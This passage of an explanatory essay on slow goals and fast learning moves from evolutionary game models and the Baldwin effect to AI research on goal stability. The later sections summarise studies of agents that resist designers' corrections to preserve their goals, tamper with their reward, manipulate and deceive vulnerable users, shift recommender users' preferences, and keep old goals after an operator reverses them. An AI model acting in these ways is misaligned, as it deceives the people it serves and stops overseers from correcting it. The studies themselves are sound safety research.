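When 1% of owners give up format A, A earns 0.01 less and B earns 0.01 more, so the threshold rises by 0.02. Owners whose biases were just above the old threshold now switch too. If f is the density of biases at the threshold, each owner who leaves A causes another 2f to leave. The number 2 is the game's alignment, the rate at which A's advantage over B grows as more people choose A. Adding up all the rounds of switching gives

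dx/dt = x g(x) / (1 − 2f),

where g(x) is the growth rate of firms that use A. With f = 0.25, behaviour changes twice as fast as selection alone would change it. When f reaches 1/2, each owner who leaves causes another to leave, and the equilibrium disappears, as at a fold.

To see this happen, suppose that 60% of owners prefer B, 10% have a bias towards A above 1, and 30% are moderates with biases between 0.4 and 0.8, most of them near 0.6. Initially everyone who likes A uses it:

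| Moment | Owners who like A | Firms using A | Threshold θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 40% | 0.20 |
| First moderates switch | 30% | 30% | 0.40 |
| Just before the jump | 28% | 25% | 0.50 |
| Just after the jump | 28% | 7% | 0.86 |
| Long run | 22% | 0% | 1.00 |

Neither individual tastes nor the mix of tastes changes at the jump. Most of the remaining moderates switch their behaviour because others are switching. Anyone who judged the stability of preferences from behaviour would see almost no warning in one period, then what looked like a sudden, large change in preferences in the next.

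The jump is instantaneous only because Sandholm assumes unlimited learning speed. When he limits how fast people can switch behaviour, in an appendix, the jump becomes a short period out of equilibrium. Raising the limit shortens this period towards zero. A wider timescale gap therefore makes the change in behaviour more abrupt.

Behaviour doesn't jump in every such game. If biases are spread evenly between −3 and 2, their density is 0.2, so behaviour moves 1.7 times as fast as selection alone at first but never jumps. Behaviour also can't jump in what Sandholm calls equilibration games, where a strategy becomes less attractive as more people use it. If the two strategies are roads and each road's payoff is the share of drivers on the other, the alignment is −2 and the denominator becomes 1 + 2f. The population approaches an even split, with a threshold of zero, so every driver ends up on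 the road they like better.

The label example also shows that testing behaviour with preferences held fixed can mislead, because behaviour, the fast variable, can be stable in such a test even when preferences, the slow variable, are not. Suppose biases are spread evenly between −2 and 2 and half the firms use each format. If a few firms switch by mistake, they soon switch back, because the density of biases is only 0.25. But if the mix of biases shifts slightly towards B, B earns more, firms biased towards B multiply, and eventually every firm uses B.

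Selection also leaves some preferences untouched. In the long run, 22% of the owners in the table still like A, but they all use B because everyone else does. They earn as much as owners who like B, so selection no longer acts on the difference. Their preference for A could affect behaviour again if the formats' earnings changed.

### Preferences that other people can see

Sandholm's players know only how many people choose each strategy. If they could also see one another's preferences, a preference could benefit its holder by changing how others behave. *Two-Speed Evolution of Strategies and Preferences In Symmetric Games* (Possajennikov, 2004) compares the two cases for a large population whose members meet in random pairs.

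When people know their opponents' preferences, an outcome can be stable only if it is efficient, meaning that it gives the pair the highest fitness they can get by both using the same strategy. When they don't know those preferences, an outcome can be stable only if it is a Nash equilibrium of the fitness game.

In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two cooperators might earn 3 each and two cheats 1 each, while a cheat who meets a cooperator earns 4 and the cooperator earns 0. Suppose some people like to cooperate with anyone who shares this taste and to cheat everyone else. If tastes are visible, these people earn 3 from one another and 1 from cheats, so their taste spreads. If tastes are hidden, they can't tell whom to trust. Someone who cooperates anyway always earns less than a cheat would, so only mutual cheating can be stable.

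Most real preferences are partly visible to others. In *Dynamically Stable Preferences*, Norman (2004) gave players a slightly noisy signal of each other's biases. In coordination games, the biases that support the better of the two conventions then form a stable set. The mix of biases can still drift within that set, so this is a weaker result than a stable preference. In some prisoner's dilemmas, where cheating isn't too tempting, a set of biases that supports cooperation is also stable.

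The result for hidden preferences requires a large population. Sandholm describes a 1999 model in which people divide money in small groups and can't see each other's preferences. In this model, selection favours a taste for rejecting greedy offers, and fair division is the only stable outcome.

### Inherited goals in a simulated world

In these economic models, people quickly find out what suits their preferences, but the models don't include how they learn it. In the early 1990s, Ackley and Littman simulated both the goals and the learning. *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* (Mitchell and Forrest, 1993) describes the simulated world as a grid with food, predators and hiding places. Each simulated animal, or agent, moves one square at a time. It dies if it runs out of energy or a predator kills it, and it can reproduce once it has stored enough energy.

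Each agent inherits two small neural networks. The evaluation network scores how good the agent's present situation is, and it stays fixed for life. The action network chooses the agent's moves, and learning changes it. At each step, the agent compares its present score with the previous one. A rise makes it more likely to repeat its last action in similar situations, and a fall makes it less likely. The evaluation network serves as the agent's goal, and the initial action network as its instinct. Mutation and mating change both from one generation to the next.

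Ackley and Littman measured how long populations survived. Those with both evolution and learning lasted longest on average, closely followed by those with learning alone. Populations with evolution alone died out much sooner.

Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the simulation, because the original report had left out many settings and gave no statistical tests. They ran each type of population 4,000 times for up to 2,000 steps:

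| Population | Average survival (steps) | Runs that lasted all 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 12% |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 9% |
| Fixed random networks | 905 | 3% |
| Random movement | 864 | 3% |
| Evolution only | 837 | 2% |

The populations with learning, evolution or both ranked in the same order as in the original. Evolution alone may have done poorly partly because 2,000 steps allow few generations of selection. Replacing the neural networks with short lists of rules raised average survival to 1,277 steps with both learning and evolution, and to 1,149 with learning alone. Over these 2,000 steps, the form of the policy affected survival more than whether evolution could improve the goals.

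Learning helps even when selection hasn't shaped the goals. The course notes *Chapter 3* conclude from the original comparison that it is easier to specify what is good than what to do. A single preference for being near food can guide an agent from any direction and around any obstacle, but an instinct must get each move right.

### How learned behaviour becomes instinct

In longer runs, the relative importance of inherited goals and instincts changed. Mitchell and Forrest report that in early generations, the genes for valuing food stayed nearly constant across the population, while the genes for approaching it varied. Agents had to learn to approach food, so a mutation that damaged the goal was harmful. Later, the genes for approaching food became nearly constant, and the genes for valuing it began to vary.

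Ackley and Littman interpreted this as the Baldwin effect, in which learning helps a species evolve an inborn version of what its members once had to learn. Although parents don't pass on what they learned, learning keeps alive the individuals who have part of the right instinct, which gives later mutations and matings time to supply the rest.

Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, demonstrated the effect with a deliberately difficult problem. An organism has 20 possible neural connections and benefits only if all 20 are set correctly. Each gene can fix a connection as present or absent, or leave it open to learning. During its life, an organism tries up to 1,000 random settings of its open connections and keeps the correct combination if it finds it. The sooner it succeeds, the more offspring it has.

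Without learning, an organism with random genes has about one chance in a million of getting every connection right, and one with 19 correct connections does no better than one with none. Learning makes partly correct genes useful. An organism with 10 connections set correctly by its genes and 10 left to learning has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the right settings on each attempt, or about 62% over its lifetime. One with only five left to learning needs 32 attempts on average, so it tends to have more offspring. The population could therefore improve one gene at a time. In Hinton and Nowlan's simulations, evolution never solved the problem without learning.

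Learning also slows the last part of the process. An organism with two connections left to learning needs four attempts on average to set them correctly, so fixing them in its genes saves only a few attempts. Hinton and Nowlan found very little selection pressure on the last few genes. Mitchell and Forrest add that if a trait were too easy to learn, there would be little pressure to make it inborn.

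The Baldwin effect works only if an organism can recognise success before it can achieve it by instinct. Hinton and Nowlan suggest that some inherited traits may therefore have begun as goals of an organism's ancestors. In Ackley and Littman's simulation, once agents had evolved to approach food from birth, they had less need to value it.

Whether instinct replaces learning depends on how fast the world changes. In simulations by Pontes, agents evolved reflexes for patterns that stayed the same across generations, and learning for patterns that changed between generations but held steady within a lifetime. Learning built on reflexes that had evolved earlier. An inborn value system evolved alongside the behaviour and provided the reinforcement for learning.

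### Shielding

The Baldwin effect can remove the selection pressure that kept a goal accurate. Ackley and Littman called a related effect shielding. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo explain that a well-adapted, hard-wired action network can protect a badly adapted learning network from selection. In this simulation, the inherited part of learning is the evaluation network, so good instincts can keep bad goals from being selected out. They say such effects appear in runs of more than 3 million steps, far longer than their own.

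Suppose an agent is born approaching food, but a mutation makes it value food slightly less than empty ground. It still eats and reproduces, so selection against the mutation is weak, and further mutations can accumulate. If a goal's weight is stored as four bits and each bit flips with probability 0.001 per generation, the chance that none has flipped after 500 generations is about 14%. The goal then drifts, much as a trained network's parameters drift in directions that barely change its loss.

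The protection is incomplete, because the agent keeps learning from its bad goal. Each time it approaches food, its score falls and the instinct weakens. If each meal weakens the instinct by 1%, the instinct still has 82% of its original strength in an agent that reproduces after 20 meals, so the bad goal does little harm. After 200 meals, only 13% is left. A goal that seemed harmless in short-lived agents could kill longer-lived ones, or ones that learned faster.

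When the instinct is good and the goal is bad, slow learning lets the error persist because it does less damage, which reverses the usual worry about fast learning. Fast learning does more damage in this case, but it also exposes the error to selection. A long record of good behaviour is therefore consistent with either a good goal or a bad one that has had little chance to affect behaviour.

### Rewards chosen by their results

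Computer scientists have used the same arrangement deliberately. Singh and colleagues defined an optimal reward as the one that leads a learning agent to the highest fitness. As Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, adapt the definition, it is

R* = the reward R that maximises E[F(h, environment)],

where h is the history of the agent's policy as it learns from R, F is the fitness of that history, and E is the average over possible histories. The definition judges a reward by what an agent does while learning from it, not by how closely the reward resembles fitness. For instance, an animal can't learn from the number of its grandchildren, because it will usually be dead before the result is known. A reward for eating may serve its genes better, although eating isn't the same thing as reproducing.

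DeepMind used a two-speed version in 2019 for agents that played a capture-the-flag video game. Each agent learned to maximise its own internal reward, while slower selection among the agents adjusted those rewards so that agents won more often. The designers fixed winning as the top-level objective, so the evolved rewards were closer to subgoals.

Natural selection has no such fixed objective. Abrantes and colleagues point out that when many agents evolve together, each one's fitness depends on what the others do. As the others learn, R* moves, so the evolution of rewards has no clear fixed point. Borkar's theorem therefore doesn't cover such a population.

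Their solution is to stop evolving the reward and instead give every agent a fixed one for the survival and reproduction of its genes, including copies in its relatives. The agents learn the rest. In two simple simulated environments, this produced agents that survived and reproduced better than those from a leading evolutionary method. But because the goal is fixed, the result doesn't show that a slowly evolving goal is stable. The reward also comes from outside the agent, which they note is possible only in a simulation.

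### Does a wider gap make a bad goal worse?

If learning is much faster than selection, a faulty goal may do its damage before selection can correct it. Suppose a new food appears that animals like but that harms them. Let d be the error in their inherited goal and e the resulting error in their behaviour. Initially d is 1 and e is 0, because nobody has tried the food. If behaviour follows the goal at rate a, and selection corrects the goal at rate b, then

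de/dt = a(d − e)

dd/dt = −bd

With b at 1% per generation, the behavioural error rises to a peak and then falls:

| Learning speed ÷ selection speed | Peak error in behaviour | Generations until the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 100 |
| 10 | 77% | 26 |
| 100 | 95% | 4.7 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 0.7 |

At the highest ratio, animals learn within one generation to behave almost entirely as their mistaken goal dictates, while selection corrects less than 1% of the error in that goal. If the population dies out when the error in behaviour passes 90%, it survives at a ratio of 10 but not at 100. So the argument that a wide gap is dangerous holds when the damage is irreversible.

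It is weaker when the damage is temporary and proportional to the error. The total error in behaviour over all time is 1/b, or 100 generations of the full error, whatever the learning speed. Faster learning makes the harm come sooner without increasing the total, but halving the speed of selection doubles the total. Widening the gap by slowing the goal therefore makes both the peak and the total worse, while widening it by speeding up learning makes only the peak worse.

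These equations also assume that selection can correct an error in the goal before it affects behaviour. Real selection acts only through behaviour, so a slow learner's mistaken goal could last much longer than the table implies. When the goal is right, a wide gap between the speeds of learning and evolution is useful. Mitchell and Forrest note that learning lets organisms respond to changes that happen too fast for evolution to follow. Slow learning would make the animals in the example safer when the harmful food appeared, but worse off when their usual food ran out and they had to find another.

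A designer can pause learning or correct the reward as soon as they find an error, without waiting for generations to pass. But shielding can hide the error as long as the agent keeps behaving well.

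## What if the fast policy gains by changing the goal?

An animal's behaviour helps to determine which goals spread through its population, but the animal doesn't act in order to change them. A policy that plans ahead might do so. Suppose the delivery company pays its dispatchers a daily bonus for serving the current mission, and a mission that favours speed is easier to serve than one that favours remote villages. One day the dispatchers put on a display of express runs, which costs them c in that day's bonus but impresses the managers, who shift the mission towards speed by ε. Every later bonus is then larger by εb, where b is the gain in daily bonus from shifting the mission all the way from 0 to 1.

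With a discount factor of γ, the later gains are worth εb(γ + γ² + …) today, so steering the mission pays when

εbγ/(1 − γ) > c

Since the planning horizon is 1/(1 − γ), this means that the horizon must exceed 1 + c/(εb) days. For b = 1 and c = 0.1, the thresholds are:

| ε | Steering pays if γ exceeds | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.909 | 11 days |
| 0.001 | 0.990 | 101 days |
| 0.0001 | 0.999 | 1,001 days |

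Timescale separation therefore protects the goal only from short-sighted policies. At ε = 0.001, dispatchers with γ = 0.995 (a horizon of 200 days) would lose 0.1 on each display and get back 0.199. They would therefore put on a display every day, and the mission would move by 0.5 in 500 days.

Applications of the convergence theorems usually assume that the learner is fast and that it finds the best response to the goal as it stands. Far-sighted dispatchers settle on routes that include the displays, so their fast equilibrium λ(y) differs from that of short-sighted dispatchers. Reduced dynamics calculated for short-sighted dispatchers would therefore miss the drift.

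An anchor helps more than slowness. If a charter of strength k pulls the mission back, each shift fades by a fraction εk per day, and its total value can't exceed b/k, however patient the dispatchers are. If k is above b/c, which is 10 in this example, the dispatchers never gain by steering, at any horizon or speed ratio. A weak anchor helps little, since k = 2 raises the threshold at ε = 0.001 only from 0.990 to 0.992. The anchor also works only if the dispatchers can't rewrite the charter.

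### Which agents want to keep their goals?

The dispatchers profit from steering because each day's bonus depends on the mission in force that day. An agent that judged the future by its present goal would see the same shift as a loss. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued for goal preservation before Bostrom did. Self-Aware Systems' *rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a page on Omohundro's website, describes exceptions in which a system under pressure lets its goals change. A very poor system might accept payment for promoting a marketer's products, and a defeated military system might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction.

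The two conditions that Everitt and colleagues set for harmless self-modification in 2016, foresight and scoring by the present goal, separate three kinds of agent. Take their chess program, which can set its own utility to 1. Suppose that it normally earns 0.5 per move, would earn only 0.1 by its original standard once it stopped trying to win, and has γ = 0.99, so that the discount weights add up to 100:

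| Agent | Scores the future by | Expects its later moves to follow | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the goal it will have then | either policy | 50 | 100 |
| Ignorant | its present goal | its present policy | 50 | 50 |
| Realistic | its present goal | the policy it will have then | 50 | 10 |

The hedonistic agent has an incentive to change its goal. Everitt and colleagues proved that always choosing a utility of 1 is optimal for it, since no policy can score higher. The ignorant agent doesn't foresee that a new goal would change its behaviour, so it is indifferent to the change and may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent keeps its goal or makes only changes that don't reduce its performance as measured by the original goal.

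*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already proved a similar result for agents that modify themselves only for a strict gain. The proof covers the discount factor as well as the utility function, so a short-sighted agent of this kind has no reason to lengthen its horizon.

If the goal can move only by ε at a time, a hedonistic agent still has a motive to change it, but needs longer to do so. A realistic agent has a motive to preserve its current goal, but that doesn't keep the original goal in place. After noise has moved its goal, it judges by the new goal and protects that one instead. It also resists its designers' corrections. If they intended its utility function to change as it learned what they wanted, it would prefer to become an agent that no longer learns, which would freeze its slowly changing goal.

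### Removing the motive to tamper

Designers who want to correct an agent's goal need an agent that neither tries to change the goal itself nor resists their changes. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses causal diagrams to look for such designs. An agent can have a motive to influence a quantity only if a chain of arrows in the diagram leads from its actions through that quantity to its reward. If the designers remove every such chain, the motive disappears, however capable the agent becomes.

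Their main example is a grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the program that calculates the reward starts out favouring rocks. Passing the user corrects the program. The agent can also step on two special squares, which switch the reward for rocks and for diamonds between −1 and +1. The best plan depends on how the agent evaluates the future:

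| How the agent plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward the program will give | Sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything |
| Uses the present reward function and foresees how a new one would change its behaviour | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Uses the present reward function and plans as if it would keep that function | Lets the user correct it and collects diamonds |
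| Treats the right reward function as a fact to discover from a user it trusts | Goes straight to the user, then collects diamonds |

The third agent closely resembles the ignorant agent of 2016, but its indifference now serves as a safety feature. It plans as if its goal were constant, even though the goal can change. This satisfies the assumption behind the usual two-timescale argument, so the ordinary reduced dynamics apply again. The goal can still drift through side effects, because the agent's indifference also leaves it with no motive to protect the goal from accidents. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice between the second and third designs depends on whether protection from accidents matters more than letting the user make changes.

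The fourth agent can plan for corrections before they arrive, but it needs an accurate model of how the user's feedback relates to what they want. If that model is wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative.

All these results assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents can inspect the reward function, changing it might help the agent, for instance by convincing them that the agent will cooperate. A fixed reward function can also receive false information. In another version of the grid, the agent can attach pictures of diamonds to its own camera and collect rewards for them. The paper's remedy is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about where the diamonds are, which requires the reward function to interpret those beliefs correctly.

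### A slow outer loop can add foresight

The horizon inequality suggests a simpler precaution, which is to set γ to zero so that the fast policy has no incentive to pursue long-term gains. However, the fast learner's discount factor may not be the only source of foresight in the system. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested what happens when a short-sighted learner is trained inside a second, slower training process.

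In one test, an agent repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1, so it is worthwhile only if the discount factor γ exceeds 0.5. The agents had γ = 0, and without an outer loop they learned to defect, as the designers intended.

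Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly adjusts all the learning rates. With large populations, the learners often learned to cooperate. Each learner still ignored the future, but those that happened to cooperate were benefiting from their own earlier cooperation when the outer loop compared scores, so they scored higher and were copied. More frequent comparisons and larger populations made cooperation more likely.

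A longer horizon only partly explained the cooperation. When the experimenters replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximised total reward over a set number of steps, cooperation appeared only if that number was greater than one. But population-based training could produce cooperation even when it compared scores after every step. An agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so its current reward tends to be higher, and selection can favour cooperation because of this correlation. A similar error occurred in Q-learning with γ = 0 and no outer loop, which kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs.

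The third experiment simulated a news recommender that had to predict what users would click. Showing users a topic increased their interest in it, and users who disliked the top article became less likely to return. The recommender could therefore become more accurate by predicting better or by making its users more predictable. Population-based training made it learn faster and predict more accurately, but users' interests also changed faster and further. When compared at the same accuracy, population-based training produced a larger shift in interests only above about 60% accuracy, which suggests that weaker learners couldn't improve by making users more predictable.

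Krueger and colleagues proposed moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that it doesn't benefit from its own earlier influence. This brought cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma close to its original level, apart from a few settings where it reached 20%, but the method didn't work well in the news simulation. The researchers built the possibility of influence into all these environments, so we can't infer from the experiments how common the problem is. The experiments do show that adding a slower loop can create a motive to change the environment even when the reward and the fast learner's discount factor stay the same.

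### Systems that change the preferences they serve

The goal in the news example was the designers' own, but many systems serve their users' preferences. In these systems, the fast variable x is what the system shows users, and the slow variable y is what they want. A recommender that earns more from easily satisfied users has the same incentive as the dispatchers.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated this case in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. The simulated users' preferences gradually moved towards whatever the users expected to enjoy, given what the system showed them. Users with certain preferences also chose more predictably, which made them more profitable. The researchers compared a short-sighted recommender with one that planned ahead, and scored each one's choices by three sets of preferences: those the users had at the time,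 those they had started with, and those they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Far-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted recommender satisfied its users best when judged by the preferences it had given them, and worst when judged by the preferences they would otherwise have had. The short-sighted one moved users in the same direction, but less. The last recommender, whose objective counted all three scores equally, gave up about 30% of the engagement and kept users much closer to the two reference points. Penalised training also worked with a model of users learned from past choices, which is all a real company would have. However, the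 experimenters designed the simulation to reward manipulation, and their penalty discourages beneficial changes in taste as well as harmful ones.

Language models can learn to influence users selectively. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, they learned to identify and target those users while treating the others appropriately. An average over all users could easily hide this. If the preferences of that 2% moved by 0.5 and nobody else's changed, the average would move by only 0.01.

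Evidence from real platforms is less direct. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment with a temporary content-moderation campaign. The recommender learned from what users did during the campaign, and the platform remained more engaging after the campaign ended. The experiment measured engagement rather than preferences, so users' preferences may not have changed. But it shows how a fast learner can make the effects of a temporary disturbance last.

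A long planning horizon can give a system a reason to change a user's preferences, though a short one isn't always safer. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would enjoy them if he came to believe them. Showing him the first one scores −100, and each later one scores +100. A system that adds up his reactions as they occur scores highest by converting him if it plans more than two steps ahead. The paper proves a general version for cases with two possible sets of preferences and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the average reward is higher after the change by some fixed margin, a system with a long enough horizon will always have a reason to cause the change.

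Clickbait is the reverse case, because it brings reward immediately and loses users' trust later. If it added 0.1 to the reward today and subtracted 0.001 on every later day, only a system with γ below 0.990 would use it. Lowering γ removes some motives for influence and creates others, so no single value is safe for every kind of influence.

Carroll and colleagues also compared eight objectives for a system whose users' preferences change. Serving the user's final preferences gives the system a strong incentive to manipulate them. Serving the initial ones is like freezing the goal. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the system learns what he wants, it will work to keep him believing in them, even if that makes him miserable. Another character, Derek, wants to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that served his initial ambition would push him into it and keep him there.

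The most cautious of the eight objectives allows a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the user could have. In Bob's case, the only such policy is to do nothing. The paper concludes that all eight objectives either risk harmful influence or are too cautious to be practical. The examples seem to support this, though a designer who knew which changes a user would welcome could do better in a particular case.

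A more recent proposal, *Constructive Alignment* (2026), limits how much a policy can influence users' preferences without deciding which preferences are right. It compares users' preferences with how they would have developed under a reference policy, then limits both the shift in a single step and the total shift. The single-step limit only slows the change, while the total limit keeps preferences within a set distance of that comparison. Someone still has to choose the reference policy and measure the preferences.

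Users can also steer the system. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user who decides rationally whether to open an item but impulsively how long to stay. Suppose useful videos are worth 1 to her and tempting ones 0.95, but she spends twice as long on the tempting ones. A system that maximises viewing time will recommend the tempting ones unless she refuses them often enough to change its estimate of her.

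When other users' tastes make the system hard for a user to influence, she benefits from refusing videos only if her horizon exceeds 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 steps. With a shorter horizon, she ends up serving the system's objective. If she can click a "not interested" button that lowers her payoff by 0.1, the threshold falls to 12.5 steps, because she can signal her taste without giving up so many videos. The model assumes the system already knows how each type of user behaves, so it leaves out the time needed to learn this.

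### Who leads and who follows?

In game-theoretic terms, Shirali's user is the leader and the system is the follower. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, showed that relative update speed can determine these roles. If one side updates many times between the other's moves, it has time to find its best response. The slower side leads because it can choose its move with that response in mind.

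For example, if a spam filter stays the same for months, spammers write messages to get past it, and the filter's owner leads. If the filter retrains every few hours and the spammers change their messages once a week, the spammers must plan for how the filter will react, so they lead. Ride-sharing drivers have sometimes used the same advantage by logging off together, waiting for the pricing algorithm to raise fares in response to the apparent shortage, and then logging back on.

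This gives the delivery company a reason to change its mission slowly. If the managers revised it every hour in response to routes that changed once a week, the dispatchers could choose routes to produce the mission they wanted. If the mission changes yearly and the routes change daily, the managers lead, and the dispatchers adapt their routes to the mission.

Leading with a slow rule can leave both sides worse off than following with a fast one. In one of Zrnic and colleagues' examples, a company predicts an outcome from data that people can alter, within a limit, to get a higher prediction. Suppose the limit is 2, the true relationship has strength 1 and there is no noise. When the company leads, its loss is 0.4 and the people's gain is 0.4. When the people lead, the company's loss falls to 0.25 and the people's gain rises to 0.5.

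The slower side also has to anticipate how the faster side will adapt. In Zrnic and colleagues' method, a slow decision-maker tries a slightly altered rule, waits for the other side to adapt, and judges the rule by the result. If the managers instead improved the mission only for the routes they currently saw, they would be slow but would not anticipate how those routes might change. The upper level in Feudal Q-learning has the same limitation.

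Finally, the fast side must respond to the current rule. A far-sighted follower may accept a loss today to influence the leader's next rule, as the dispatchers did with their displays. In *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022) studied leaders who are learning about such a follower. Their remedy is for the leader to react more slowly to each piece of evidence, for example by withholding it from the leader's learning algorithm for D rounds. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the follower will then sacrifice at most γᴰ/(1 − γ) in any round to mislead the leader. With γ = 0.99, a delay of 688 rounds brings this limit below 0.1.

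A display's value to the dispatchers falls exponentially with the length of a delay, but only in proportion to the update rate ε. With γ = 0.995, if the managers waited 138 days before acting on a display, its value to the dispatchers would halve and it would no longer be worthwhile. Halving ε would do the same. But to cut the value by a factor of 1,000, the managers would have to update the mission 1,000 times more slowly or wait about 1,380 days. The delay leaves ε unchanged, so they can still revise the mission at the usual rate once the evidence reaches them.

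A more patient follower requires a longer delay, and no fixed delay works for every γ below 1. The delay also slows the leader's learning, because it holds back honest evidence too. Haghtalab and colleagues reduce this slowdown by collecting evidence in batches and using algorithms that still work when responses are slightly misleading. For a company whose customers' needs are changing, a long delay would still leave the mission out of date.

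## Do language models keep their goals while they adapt?

Leaders and followers in those models have separate rules for the goal and the tactics, and each rule has its own speed. A language model, which is a neural network that predicts text, doesn't have separate rules for the two. Developers set its weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, by training it. While people use the model, the weights normally stay fixed and only the context changes, meaning the text the model is currently reading, including its instructions and its own earlier answers. Agents built on language models often also keep a memory, such as notes from earlier tasks.

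This looks like timescale separation, with the goal in the slow weights and the tactics in the fast context. But operators usually give an agent its goal in a system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of the context. That goal is part of the fast-changing text, although its own wording stays the same. Researchers have therefore tested three places where a goal might be:

| Place | How it changes | What the tests measure |
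|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The wording stays fixed while the text after it grows | Whether the agent still follows its instruction |
| Memory, tools and workflow | After each task | Whether experience changes what the agent does or refuses to do |
| Weights | Only in training | Whether training on one task changes behaviour on others |

None of these tests measures a goal directly. A model can follow an instruction without having it as a goal, just as a temporary driver can follow today's route sheet exactly and a different one tomorrow.

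### Instructions in a long conversation

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025, *Technical Report*) had agents manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told each agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and the two goals required different stocks. Over 30 simulated quarters, each agent received news articles and emails containing arguments for the other goal but no orders to switch.

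The drift score compares each run with one that had no such pressure. If an agent without pressure invests 80% of its budget in line with its goal, but only 60% under pressure, its score is 0.2. Over 20 runs with different stocks and messages, agents with a plainly worded profit goal averaged between 0.51 and 0.93, and those with an emissions goal averaged between 0.25 and 0.37. Telling the agent that this was its "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly for all four models.

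In a harder test, the agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then return to cutting emissions. Agents drifted more the longer they had pursued profit, and they more often erred by keeping old stocks than by buying new ones of the wrong kind. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words). GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 quarters.

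Distance from the instruction doesn't seem to explain the drift, since most of it disappeared when Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a single token repeated to the same length. Drift increased as they replaced more of the agent's own past messages with nonsense. They concluded that agents imitate the patterns in their context, though most of the correlations supporting this were not statistically significant.

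If they are right, the agent resembles the delivery company whose managers shift the mission towards the routes the vans already drive. If the instruction influences an agent as much as ten past decisions do, then after 30 decisions that served a temporary subgoal, those decisions influence the agent three times as much as the instruction does.

### Inherited drift

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test on newer models, with 10 seeds. Their drift score at each step is

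0.5 − 0.5 × (S − W)/B,

where S is the amount in stocks that suit the goal, W is the amount in stocks that suit the opposite goal, and B is the total budget. An agent with 80% in the right stocks and 20% in the wrong ones scores 0.2. The score depends only on current holdings, so an agent that corrects its mistakes can return to zero. The score that Arike and colleagues used for purchases was cumulative, so an early mistake continued to count.

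Apart from minor fluctuations, every newer model had zero drift over the 30 steps. Each model then took over from GPT-4o mini, which had drifted over its own 30 steps, and continued for another 10. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not drifted on their own, adopted its drift. Models that reason before answering resisted the drift better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal.

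The temporary-subgoal test gave similar results. After 32 steps on the subgoal, most newer models switched when required, although Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still drifted noticeably. When models instead continued from GPT-4o mini's record of this test, only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within 10 steps. The others could state the goal and often put new money into the right stocks while keeping the wrong ones they already held.

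In another test, Menon and colleagues reversed the goal by editing the system prompt after 15 steps. They also tested what happened when a user's message contradicted the system prompt from the start. Three models that looked alike under ordinary pressure behaved quite differently:

| Model | Ordinary pressure | Taking over a record of drift | Operator reverses the goal | User contradicts the system prompt |
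|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | No lasting drift | Returns to the goal | Switches | Always follows the system prompt |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No lasting drift | Adopts the drift | Switches | Usually follows the user |
| Qwen3-235B | No lasting drift | Adopts the drift | Keeps the old goal | Follows the system prompt more often than most |

Qwen3-235B abandoned its goal in one test and clung to it in another, but in both it continued the behavior shown in the record. The same habit could produce zero drift under ordinary pressure, because an agent that starts well and repeats its earlier behavior will keep doing well. Zero drift over 30 steps is therefore weak evidence that the instruction still controls the agent.

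GPT-5.1's results are also consistent with the model having no lasting goal of its own, because it followed the current system prompt, including after the reversal. Operators want this from a correctable agent, but it means that anyone who can edit the prompt can change the goal.

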